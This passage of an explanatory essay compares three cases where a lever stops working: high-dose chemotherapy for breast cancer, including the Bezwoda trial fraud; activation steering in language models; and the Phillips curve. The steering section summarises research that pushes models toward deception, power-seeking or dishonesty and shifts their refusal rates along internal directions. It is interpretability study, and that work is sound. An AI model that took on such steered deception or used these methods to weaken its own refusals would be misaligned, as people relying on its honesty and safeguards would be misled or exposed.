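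The adjuvant trials had similar results with many more patients. *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (2011) pools 15 trials, which CancerNetwork says included 6,210 women. The hazard ratio was 0.87 for relapse or death and 0.94 for death alone (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.02). High doses may have prevented a few deaths, but that is a small benefit for such a large increase in dose.

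Some oncologists still think particular groups benefit. CancerConnect's *High-Dose Chemotherapy & Stem Cell Transplant For Breast Cancer* describes a 20-year follow-up of women with triple-negative cancer (a type that hormone drugs don't treat), in which 52.9% were alive after high doses, compared with 37.5% after conventional doses. Neither pooled analysis found a subgroup that clearly lived longer with high doses, and researchers who check enough subgroups will usually find one that looks promising. The triple-negative result is a reason to run another trial, but not a good reason to offer transplants again.

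### Bezwoda's false results

For several years the best evidence for transplants was fraudulent. Werner Bezwoda, an oncologist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, reported two randomized trials in which high doses greatly improved survival. He published the first in 1995 and said it included 90 patients with metastatic disease. He presented the second at a 1999 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and said it included about 150 patients with high-risk primary cancer.

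American researchers wanted to run a large international trial to confirm the second result, so they went to Johannesburg to check the records. Weiss and colleagues (2000), in *High-dose chemotherapy for high-risk primary breast cancer*, report that they saw only a limited number of records, all from patients on high doses. After the visit, Bezwoda admitted giving the control group a different treatment from the one described.

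Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge (2001) report in *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa* that auditors later found records for 61 of the 90 patients in the 1995 trial, and that only 25 seemed to have received the treatment in the protocol. Of these, 22 were in the high-dose group. The auditors found no sign of acceptable randomization in either trial. Bezwoda had reported no deaths from the treatment, but the auditors found at least three possible ones, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent*, whose headline misdates the 1995 paper.

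The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* retracted the paper, and ASCO advised against transplants for breast cancer outside clinical trials. Nobody knows how many women had a transplant because of the fraud. The fraud can't have started the boom, since most of the six-fold increase happened before the paper came out. It probably prolonged the boom, because this was the first randomized trial to favor high doses in advanced breast cancer, and doctors who doubted the uncontrolled studies could cite it.

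### Saturation and selection

Even without the fraud, the argument for high doses contained two separate mistakes. One was to assume that the benefit would keep growing with the dose. Raising the dose did help when doses were low, but the benefit then leveled off, a form of regime breakdown called saturation.

Toxicity kept rising with the dose. In CALGB 9344, side effects increased even though survival didn't improve. CancerNetwork reports that in a Canadian transplant trial, more patients in the high-dose group died from the treatment itself. High doses of alkylating agents can also cause leukemia years later. The dose itself causes this harm, so it isn't an off-target effect if the lever is the dose. Survival depends on both the benefit and the harm, so once the benefit is flat, raising the dose further can only make things worse. The pooled survival figures slightly favor high doses,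 so the average patient in those trials hadn't clearly reached that point, but she went through much harsher treatment for little or no extra life.

The flattening applies to the size of each dose, and other ways of intensifying treatment still worked. In CALGB 9741, doctors shortened the time between cycles, which leaves a tumor less time to regrow. This reduced deaths by 31% compared with conventional timing in an interim analysis, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Dose-Dense Adjuvant Chemotherapy Reduces Mortality and Recurrence in Node-Positive Breast Cancer*. Larger doses and shorter gaps both raise the amount of drug per week, so they count as the same kind of change in Hryniuk's measure. But their effects were quite different, so the result depended on how doctors raised the weekly amount, much as the force from Woodward's spring depends on how someone stretches it.

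The other mistake was about who received transplants. Doctors chose women who were fit enough to survive one, and often only those whose tumors had already responded to ordinary chemotherapy. Such women tend to live longer whichever treatment they get next. Their health was a shared cause of getting a high dose and living longer.

The trial by Stadtmauer and colleagues shows roughly how strong this filter was. They enrolled 553 women, but only 310 responded to the first round of chemotherapy and 199 entered the randomized comparison. An uncontrolled study that counted only women who reached the transplant stage would have left out most of those who started, including many with the worst prospects. The survival figures also suggest that the early reports were too optimistic. In the registry, 32% of transplant patients were alive without progression after three years, while in the trial, 32%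 of the transplant group were alive after three years, with or without progression. This comparison is rough because the two groups of patients weren't identical.

CALGB 9082 compared high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant to intermediate-dose chemotherapy in 785 women with early-stage breast cancer that had spread to many lymph nodes. Survival was no better with high doses, but patients in the study did better than those in earlier studies of standard treatment, according to Oncology NEWS International's *High- vs Intermediate-Dose Chemotherapy in Stage II/IIIa Breast Cancer* (2001). The intermediate dose may itself have been an improvement, but careful patient selection would produce the same pattern. Without the intermediate-dose group, anyone comparing the transplant patients with those in earlier studies would have credited the transplant for the better results.

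Researchers could reduce this bias without randomizing patients. Berry and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared 441 transplant patients from a registry with 635 similar patients from standard-dose trials. Its results broadly matched those of the randomized trials, although transplant patients did somewhat better at four and five years than in the randomized data. Choosing similar patients seems to have removed most of the apparent benefit.

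### What the data of 1990 could have shown

Better comparisons might have exposed the selection problem by 1990, but they could not have shown the dose at which the benefit stopped growing. The randomized trials of dose had tested only standard and lower doses, and even CALGB 8541's first results did not appear until 1994.

A simple invented model shows the difficulty. Suppose the standard dose kills 90% of a tumor's cells, and each further dose of that size kills 90% of the rest. Now suppose that in a second tumor, 1% of the cells are completely resistant to the drug. If D is the dose as a multiple of the standard one, the surviving fractions are:

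first tumor: 10^(−D)
second tumor: 0.99 × 10^(−D) + 0.01

| Dose (multiple of standard) | Cells surviving, no resistance | Cells surviving, 1% resistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |

Up to the standard dose, the two tumors are almost impossible to tell apart in patients. At five times that dose, the second has about a thousand times as many surviving cells as the first. Manheim and Garrabrant's term for this is model insufficiency, because the simple curve left out resistant cells that were there all along. Real tumors are more complicated, and resistance may not fully explain why high doses failed. But the example shows why we can learn almost nothing about five times the standard dose from good evidence that half of it is too little.

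Testing a small dose increase might not have settled the question. On the laboratory curve, raising the dose by half should have left about 3% of cells alive instead of 10%, so a flat result like the one in CALGB 9344 would have been a serious warning. But supporters of transplants argued that only a very large increase would overcome resistance. If so, doses just above the standard would bring no added benefit, but much higher doses would.

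Only randomized trials at transplant doses could test that claim, and they were slow. Stadtmauer and colleagues enrolled their trial's first patient in 1990 and reported the results in 2000. Berry and colleagues say such trials had trouble recruiting patients, partly because patients and doctors saw the two treatments as offering different chances of a cure. In 1990 it was reasonable to think that transplants might work, and therefore to run the trials, but much less reasonable to offer transplants widely before the results came in.

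### Project Optimus and the maximum tolerated dose

Oncologists have usually chosen the dose of a new cancer drug by giving increasing amounts to small groups of patients until the side effects become too severe. The highest acceptable dose is called the maximum tolerated dose. This method doesn't find the dose at which the benefit levels off, so it makes sense only if the benefit keeps increasing up to the maximum tolerated dose.

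That assumption is even weaker for newer drugs that block a particular molecule in cancer cells, because once a dose blocks nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose can add little. These drugs usually reach their full effect before their maximum toxicity, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses. On its *Project Optimus* page, the FDA asks companies to compare several doses in randomized trials, as early in development as possible. The agency finalized its guidance in August 2024 (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs*).

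The project has had some effect. In its annual report for 2025, the FDA names two new lung cancer drugs, sunvozertinib and zongertinib, whose makers ran randomized dose comparisons before approval. The agency approved the lower dose of each. In *Dr Lonial on the Impact of Project Optimus on the Phase 3* (2026), the oncologist Sagar Lonial describes a late-stage trial of iberdomide, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma, at 1 mg, which is below the maximum tolerated dose. Lonial argues that doses of drugs that work through the immune system needn't be raised until they become toxic.

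The habit of favoring high doses has not disappeared, though. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, 2026) discusses sotorasib, a lung cancer drug with an approved dose of 960 mg a day. Above 240 mg, patients' blood levels of the drug stop rising, while side effects such as diarrhea become more common. The FDA required a trial comparing the two doses, and it did not show that the higher dose was more effective. The agency and the manufacturer, Amgen, kept the dose at 960 mg anyway.

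Strohbehn and colleagues have the same worry about divarasib, a newer drug of this type that has extended survival compared with the older ones. In its first trial, tumors shrank at doses from 50 to 400 mg, with no clear sign that higher doses worked better. The company took 400 mg into larger trials. The groups in the first trial were small and not randomized, so 400 mg may still be the best dose. A trial in which divarasib beats another drug can't show whether it is, because it doesn't compare 400 mg with a lower dose.

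## Steering language models: both failures in one system

Chemotherapy trials could compare only two or three doses at a time, and each took years. With activation steering, a researcher can ask a language model the same questions at dozens of steering strengths and have the answers within hours. The method can produce both kinds of failure.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. After each layer, its internal state is a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each activation has 2,304 numbers. An activation is a point in 2,304-dimensional space, and the difference between two points gives a direction.

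Suppose researchers want to control how rude a model is. They record its activations for rude answers and for polite ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. They could also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts rudeness from a weighted sum of the numbers, and use its weights as the direction. They then add a multiple of that direction while the model writes:

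h′ = h + m·v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction, and m is the steering strength. At m = 0 the model is unchanged, and a negative m should make it more polite.

The proxy is how far the activation lies along v, and the goal is the trait in the text. They are correlated in the data that produced v, whether or not the later layers use v to produce the trait. Because the experimenter chooses m, no shared cause can explain a change in the text. Researchers can also push by the same amount in random directions to see what any disturbance of that size would do. Off-target effects are still possible because a push along v also moves the activation along similar directions.

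### When stronger steering stops working

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviors such as deception, writing styles, character types such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They added each direction at layer 15, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behavior, coherence, and relevance to the question.

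Trait scores peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Only a minority of behaviors, mostly involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the model was told to adopt the trait instead.

Steering did work before it failed. For personality traits, steered answers had an average trait score of 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 that the same model reached with a prompt. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, perhaps because adding a direction can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life.

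This is a regime breakdown, but the trait score could be falling because the model has become less inclined to show the trait or because its text has become too garbled to show anything. In one heavily steered sample from *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the answer is little more than the words "it", "just" and "right" in varying order. Its coherence score dropped by 90 points and its trait score by about 10.

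### The off-manifold account

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the two possibilities separately. For each question they wrote a pair of matching answers, one with the trait and one without. Preference is the probability of the answer with the trait as a share of the pair's total. Utility is that total, which falls when the model starts to favor nonsense over both answers. By definition,

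probability of the answer with the trait = utility × preference

As steering strength increased, preference (measured in log-odds) rose almost linearly, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. A trait score can rise and then fall even if preference never falls, because the model loses the ability to write a sensible answer.

Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They assume that a model's normal activations lie on or near a thin region of the space, called a manifold, and that the later layers have learned to handle only that region. Steering moves the activation in a straight line. A short move stays close to the manifold, but a long one ends in a region the later layers haven't learned to handle.

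Their validity-decay assumption turns this into a formula. Validity, D(m), is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the later layers can handle the steered activation, and it declines as the push gets larger. For positive strengths,

preference log-odds = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here a measures how well the push lines up with the trait, and b and c are constants. The strength m₀ is where the line passes closest to the normal region, and L and p set how quickly validity declines beyond it. When D is near 1, the log-odds rise linearly with slope a. At large m, the part that depends on the push behaves like m^(1−2p), so it levels off if p is ½ and shrinks back toward zero if p is larger. The same formula can therefore describe a benefit that levels off, as in chemotherapy, or one that disappears.

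Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts, and the curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is good evidence for the shape of the curves but weaker evidence for the manifold. With separate constants for positive and negative strengths, the preference formula has as many as nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit most smooth curves well. The fits also use only the strength and the log-odds, not a measured distance from the region.

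A simpler mechanism could explain part of the damage. Models rescale their activations to a standard size between layers. If the added vector is much larger than the original activations, the rescaled result is nearly the same for every prompt, so the model loses information about the question. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a theoretical result of this kind, which does not depend on a curved region.

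*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rises with the square of the steering strength near zero. Halving a small steering strength therefore cuts this damage to a quarter. If the benefit is roughly linear, it falls only by half, which is a good reason to steer gently.

### Changing the path and predicting the dose

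If straight lines fail because they leave the region, a curved path that follows it should work better. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curved surface to recorded activations and steered along it. On artificial data with controlled curvature, this method had little advantage over straight-line steering when the surface was nearly flat and a large advantage when it was strongly curved.

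Results in real models were mixed. On Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of choosing a power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But on the same model, straight steering raised rudeness scores by 85.7 points, compared with 26.1 for curved steering. Leaving the region probably explains some failures, but the fitted surface can't be a good guide for every trait.

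In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard to push each direction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of directions called features, many of which people can recognize. For each feature linked to refusing harmful requests, they found the weakest push that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

Features with many close neighbors needed weaker pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B, though crowding predicted only the order of the features, not the actual strengths. This is probably because a push along one feature also moves the activation along its neighbors. If the cosine between two directions is c (1 if they are parallel, 0 if perpendicular), a push of m along one moves the activation by about m·c along the other. The neighbors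 of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of hard-to-steer ones. Some features may therefore seem effective for steering because pushing along them also affects their neighbors.

### Directions that predict but do not steer

When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, Gemma 2-2B usually makes one up. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that a probe on the model's activations could nevertheless separate invented places and people from real ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

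Adding the direction from invented to real, or the reverse, should then change how often the model refuses to answer. But when steered with the difference between the two averages, the model refused less and fabricated more. A feature that responds to unfamiliar names did not change refusals even when amplified up to 50 times. A direction built from typical opening words of cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%. However, adding that direction makes those words more likely almost directly, so it is a weak test of whether the model uses its information about what is real.

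Steering worked in another case in the same experiment. The model normally wraps data in formatting marks. One direction indicated this habit, and steering along it removed the marks. They appeared in every answer below a steering strength of 2.5 and in none above 3.5, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. So the failure with invented places wasn't a general failure of steering in this model.

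Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap in a tiny model trained on number puzzles. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUC of about 0.94. They steered the model with probe weights, differences of averages, and vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely. In the best comparisons, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 others wrong.

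Steering changed how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked, so the pushes were strong enough to affect the model. A plausible explanation is that an attempt that is going well leaves a trace in the activations, but adding that trace doesn't make the model choose the right numbers, just as moving the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't fill the tank.

Other null results are harder to interpret. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models at six strengths each and corrected no false answers to trivia questions. But their best probes had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.73, and steering can't make a model produce a fact it never learned. They say that the direction may not be causal or the steering may have been badly calibrated, and that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

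A weak probe may have found a poor direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The 0.632 score was statistically significant, but this shows only that the direction carried some information about the behavior.

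Many steering directions do work. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest and then steered it toward honesty. Its honesty scores recovered to between about 62 and 77, with coherence near 88. Two of their methods steer only when the activation falls on the dishonest side of a threshold, and these damaged the model's other abilities less than constant steering did.

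*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports intermediate cases. In a Qwen model, the empathy probe scored perfectly, but steering succeeded only 65.3% of the time. In another model, adding empathy worked 94.4% of the time, but trying to remove it made the output break down.

### How a probe can read an unused signal

Training rewards a probe only for correct predictions, so the probe will use anything in the activation that correlates with the trait. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives an example. If the target in every training example is a red mug, a probe for the target's position can score perfectly by always reporting the red mug's position.

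Even a probe that reads the right information may read a copy that the model doesn't use. Suppose the probe computes w·h, the weighted sum of the activation h with weights w, and the rest of the model decides whether to refuse from another sum, u·h. Adding m·w to the activation changes that second sum by

m·(u·w)

If w and u are perpendicular, u·w is zero and the push has no effect at any strength. The two sums can still be perfectly correlated in ordinary data, because both depend on a shared cause, whether the place exists. Real models are not this linear, and Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between two such directions does not reliably predict whether steering will work.

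In their model, the part of the activation outside the probe's direction dominated the output. This part was typically about 12 times as large for invented names, and much of it served to copy the name from the question. When they removed the probe's direction, the probability that the model began its answer with "Nor" barely changed.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that removing one direction doesn't remove the information, because a new probe can often find it elsewhere in the activation. Galeone and colleagues had found two nearly perpendicular directions that both separated invented names from real ones. Their removal test shows that the model didn't need one of them, but the model may still have used the information.

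Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe into parts that the model used and parts that it didn't. They broke down the direction of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into features. They ranked these features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

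Removing features that were high in both rankings reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time, so garbled output did not cause these reversals. The probe was partly causal, but much of a push along its whole direction would have gone to features with little influence on the answers.

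An activation can also contain information that the model no longer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the parts of the activation that represent the objects, but changing those parts had no effect on the answer. The model seemed to have stopped passing information from them to the part that produces the answer. In the middle layers, changing the same parts did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there.

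### What the dose-response curves look like

A dose-response curve plots the trait against the steering strength. If a direction works but fails at high strengths, the curve should rise from zero strength, peak while most of the text is still readable, and then flatten or fall. If the direction has no causal link to the trait, the curve should stay flat, or change no more than it does for random directions, until the text becomes unreadable.

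Increasing the steering strength does not always produce a smooth rise and fall. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports one for autonomy in a 35-billion-parameter model, but not for eagerness to use tools. For that trait, moderate strengths made performance worse before a strength of 3 produced a new pattern of frequent tool use. Above 5, the model collapsed entirely.

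The two failures look the same when the model's answers become unreadable before steering affects the trait. In an invented example with three directions, direction A raises the trait score of readable answers from 20 at strength 0 to 50 at strength 2, 80 at strength 4 and 90 at strength 8. Direction B never affects the trait. Direction C would raise the score to 90, but only at strengths above 12. Unreadable answers score zero.

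| Strength | Readable answers | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 95% | 48 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 30% | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has the curve that Bas and Novak found. B and C have identical curves, although C has a real effect and B has none. Scoring only the readable answers, as *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) recommends, makes A's effect clearer but leaves B and C both at 20. Neither B nor C is useful for steering in this form. The difference between them matters when deciding whether to try another layer or a curved path, which might make C work but would not help B.

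Khan and colleagues found features that may have had no causal link to refusal. In a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never raised refusals by 10 points at any strength up to 20. Pushing strongly in the opposite direction did reduce refusals, which suggests that these features had some influence. However, Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which garbled text also lacks, so part of that reduction could have come from broken output.

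The range of strengths tested can also mislead. Anyone who tested the formatting direction only up to a strength of 2 would have seen a flat line and concluded that the direction did nothing. Testing only high strengths can miss a peak at lower ones, and a strength that works well for one model may be far too high for another. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 for Gemma, 5 for Qwen and 1 for Llama to get comparable effects.

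A direction with no specific influence on a trait can still produce a false peak. Any large disturbance might stop a model from refusing, and an automatic scorer may rate nonsense as showing the trait. Comparing the results with random pushes of the same size helps rule this out. Checking that the text changed at all, as *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) did for empathy, also helps, because a push too weak to change anything would produce a flat curve too.

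The beginning of the curve is usually the most informative part, as in the two-world example. The finished text may not change until one word becomes more probable than another, but the probabilities can shift earlier. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, preference changed almost linearly with small pushes, while utility stayed near its maximum. A small push that shifts the probabilities no more than a random push does is much better evidence of mistaken structure than a flat trait score at high strengths. This evidence would apply only to that direction in that layer, and the test could miss a direction like C, which acts only past a threshold.

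## The Phillips curve: one set of data, two diagnoses

Unlike a researcher steering a language model, a central bank can't rerun a decade with a different inflation rate. Economists mostly have to work from historical data, in which many things changed at once. Since the 1960s, they have argued over what those data show about the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation.

The curve comes from a 1958 paper by the economist A. W. Phillips, who found that wages in the United Kingdom had risen faster when unemployment was low. Benigno and Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, give the equation he fitted to data from 1861 to 1913:

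wage growth = −0.9 + 9.636 × (1/u)^1.394

Here u is the unemployment rate, and both quantities are in percent. The equation gives wage growth of −0.5% a year when unemployment is 10%, 0.1% when it is 5%, 2.8% when it is 2% and 8.7% when it is 1%. The curve is almost flat at high unemployment and very steep at low unemployment. Phillips thought this was because employers outbid each other when workers are scarce, while workers resist pay cuts even when unemployment is high.

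In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and presented it as a menu from which a government could choose less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. Inflation thus became a lever for reaching the goal of higher employment. American inflation climbed in the late 1960s, and many observers thought the government was accepting it in return for more jobs. In the 1970s the relation broke down, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

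### Why steady inflation stopped buying jobs

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this in 1967 and 1968. Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, so they build in the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall and firms hire more people. Once everyone expects the higher inflation, wages rise to match it and the extra jobs disappear.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government has estimated this curve from past data:

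inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (5 − u)

The true relation includes expectations:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − u)

As long as people expect 2% inflation, the two equations are identical, and nobody can distinguish them using data from that period. Suppose the government wants 3% unemployment instead of 5%. According to its curve, 3% unemployment comes with 3% inflation every year. Suppose also that people expect whatever inflation they saw the year before.

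| Year | Unemployment if inflation stays at 3% | Inflation needed to keep unemployment at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% |

The policy works for one year. After that, people expect 3% inflation, and unemployment goes back to 5% with prices rising faster than before. The government can keep unemployment at 3% only by surprising people with higher inflation each year.

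Robert Lucas generalized the argument in 1976. People base their expectations partly on what they know about policy, so a new policy changes their behavior, which changes the relationships that economists estimated under the old policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In the example, if people had believed an announcement that inflation would be 3%, they would have expected 3% from the start, and unemployment would not have fallen even in the first year.

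Haavelmo had described the underlying problem in 1944 with his example of the gas pedal. He said the relation between the pedal and the car's speed has little autonomy, meaning it holds only while many other things stay the same. The laws of friction have much more autonomy, because they still hold when other parts of the car change.

The government's curve in the example has little autonomy because it combines two facts. One is how inflation depends on unemployment and expected inflation, and the other is that people expected 2%. The policy changed the second fact but not the first. Similarly, a speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the record of a conference discussion, says that an underlying parameter may stay the same under a new economic regime while the average value of one variable for a given value of another changes. Here the 0.5 stayed the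 same, but average inflation at 5% unemployment changed.

This failure is closer to mistaken causal structure than to regime breakdown, although one could also call it a change of regime in which expectations are the omitted variable. Inflation of 3% isn't extreme, and raising inflation to lower unemployment would have failed at 2.5% too. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. The old data couldn't show this because expectations had hardly moved, so every rise in inflation was also a surprise.

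### A curve that good policy can hide

By the 2010s inflation seemed to have little to do with unemployment. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Furlanetto and Lepetit, 2024) explains why this didn't prove that the causal link had gone. A good central bank raises interest rates when strong demand threatens to push up prices, and cuts them when demand is weak. If it succeeds, most of the remaining inflation comes from supply shocks, such as a jump in costs, which raise prices and reduce output. The data can then show no relation between inflation and unemployment, or show them rising together, even though demand still affects inflation.

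The same thing happens with the gas pedal. A driver who keeps a steady speed over hills moves the pedal constantly, so a passenger who sees only the pedal's position and the car's speed might conclude that the pedal does nothing.

Researchers have tried to get around this by studying changes in demand unrelated to supply, or by comparing regions that share a central bank. Furlanetto and Lepetit conclude from such studies that the slope after 1990 was roughly half what it had been in the decades before, with a wide margin of error. By 2020 most economists thought the curve was real but fairly flat. In one well-known estimate, which Benigno and Eggertsson cite, a one-point fall in unemployment adds 0.34 points to inflation.

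American inflation then reached 7.3% in the summer of 2022, according to *Inflation Since the Pandemic* (Hajdini, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a review by Federal Reserve economists for the central bank's policy committee. Unemployment was low, but no lower than in early 2020, so if the curve was flat, unemployment alone could not explain the surge.

### The case for a steep section

Benigno and Eggertsson think economists had forgotten the bend in Phillips's original curve. They measure labor market tightness, θ, as the number of job vacancies divided by the number of unemployed people. Since 1960, θ has been above 1 in only two periods, the late 1960s and the years after the pandemic began, and inflation surged in both. It was also above 1 during both world wars and the Korean War, but price controls make those periods hard to use as evidence.

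Their main test uses quarterly American data from 1960 to 2022, and their equation lets the slope change at θ = 1:

inflation = constant + (b + d·D) × ln θ + controls

D is 0 when θ is below 1, and 1 otherwise. So b is the slope in an ordinary labor market, and d is the extra slope in a tight one. The inflation measure excludes food and energy. The controls are the previous quarter's inflation, a measure of supply shocks, and expected inflation. The measure of expected inflation is a two-year forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and, before 1982, the Livingston survey of forecasters.

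They estimate b at 0.22, which is not statistically different from zero, and d at 3.90. Doubling θ therefore adds about 0.15 points to inflation in an ordinary labor market and almost 3 points in a tight one. Between late 2020 and the spring of 2022, θ rose from 0.46 to 1.9. Without the bend, the estimate from the same data is that this rise added only 0.9 points to inflation. With the bend, Benigno and Eggertsson's projection for the spring of 2022 is 4.8%, not far below the actual 5.5%.

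The lever in this dispute is labor market tightness, which a central bank can reduce by raising interest rates, and the goal is low inflation. A bend at θ = 1 would be a regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the function relating tightness to inflation would change while the causal link remained. Unlike a high dose of chemotherapy, though, the lever would have a larger effect past the bend.

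To check whether the researchers had fitted the bend to the surge it was meant to explain, Hazell (2024), in *Discussion at the Reykjavík Economic Conference 2024*, estimated the steep slope using only data from 1965 to 1970. That slope fitted inflation from 2021 to 2024 well, which is impressive because the data used to estimate it were half a century older.

### Whose expectations count

Household expectations of inflation rose much more after 2020 than those of professional forecasters. The difference matters because any inflation that the expectations measure doesn't capture may look like an effect of the tight labor market. Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation* that this may explain the bend in the Phillips curve.

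They ran a similar equation on national data from 1988 to 2023. When they controlled for the Cleveland Fed's forecasts, the extra slope was 4.05, close to Benigno and Eggertsson's result. When they instead used household expectations from the University of Michigan's survey, it was 0.01. The curve's slope was then about 0.7 in both slack and tight markets, so the rise in θ from 0.46 to 1.9 would have added only about one percentage point to inflation.

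They also compared 19 American metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2024. With these data, the researchers can give each quarter its own constant, called a time fixed effect, which absorbs whatever affects all the cities equally at that date, including national supply shocks and national expectations. They therefore don't have to decide which survey to trust. They can then test whether inflation was higher in cities with tighter labor markets, and whether the difference grew once θ passed 1.

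The table gives both papers' estimates of the extra slope, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Data | Control for expectations | Extra slope when θ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| National, 1960–2022 (Benigno and Eggertsson) | Professional forecasts | 3.90 (0.82) |
| National, 1988–2023 | Professional forecasts | 4.05 (0.65) |
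| National, 1988–2023 | Household survey | 0.01 (0.84) |
| 19 cities, 2000–2024 | None | 2.86 (0.46) |
| 19 cities, 2000–2024 | Time fixed effects | −0.43 (0.59) |
| 19 cities, 2013–2024 | None | 2.09 (0.63) |
| 19 cities, 2013–2024 | Local household survey | −0.30 (0.63) |

The bend disappears when the regression uses household expectations or time fixed effects, and noise alone doesn't explain this. In the longer city comparison, the 95% interval for the extra slope runs from about −1.6 to 0.7, which excludes anything near 3.

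Benigno (2024) presented an updated equation, with data to 2024, in which supply shocks can also have a larger effect when there are more vacancies than unemployed people. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, because when Beaudry and colleagues allowed for the same effect, the extra slope was still 4.00 with professional forecasts and −0.25 with household expectations.

### Evidence from other regional studies

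Other regional studies have found a bend. Furlanetto and Lepetit describe several from before the pandemic in which inflation in American metropolitan areas responded more strongly when unemployment was low. These studies are useful because individual cities have had tight labor markets more often than the country as a whole. Cerrato and Gitti found that the curve was three times as steep from March 2021 to August 2022 as it was before the pandemic.

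Whether the data show a bend seems to depend largely on the time fixed effects. Beaudry and colleagues note that later work by Gitti, which found a bend, did not include a full set of them. Hajdini and colleagues report that Barnichon and Shapiro also saw the bend disappear in metropolitan data once they added time fixed effects.

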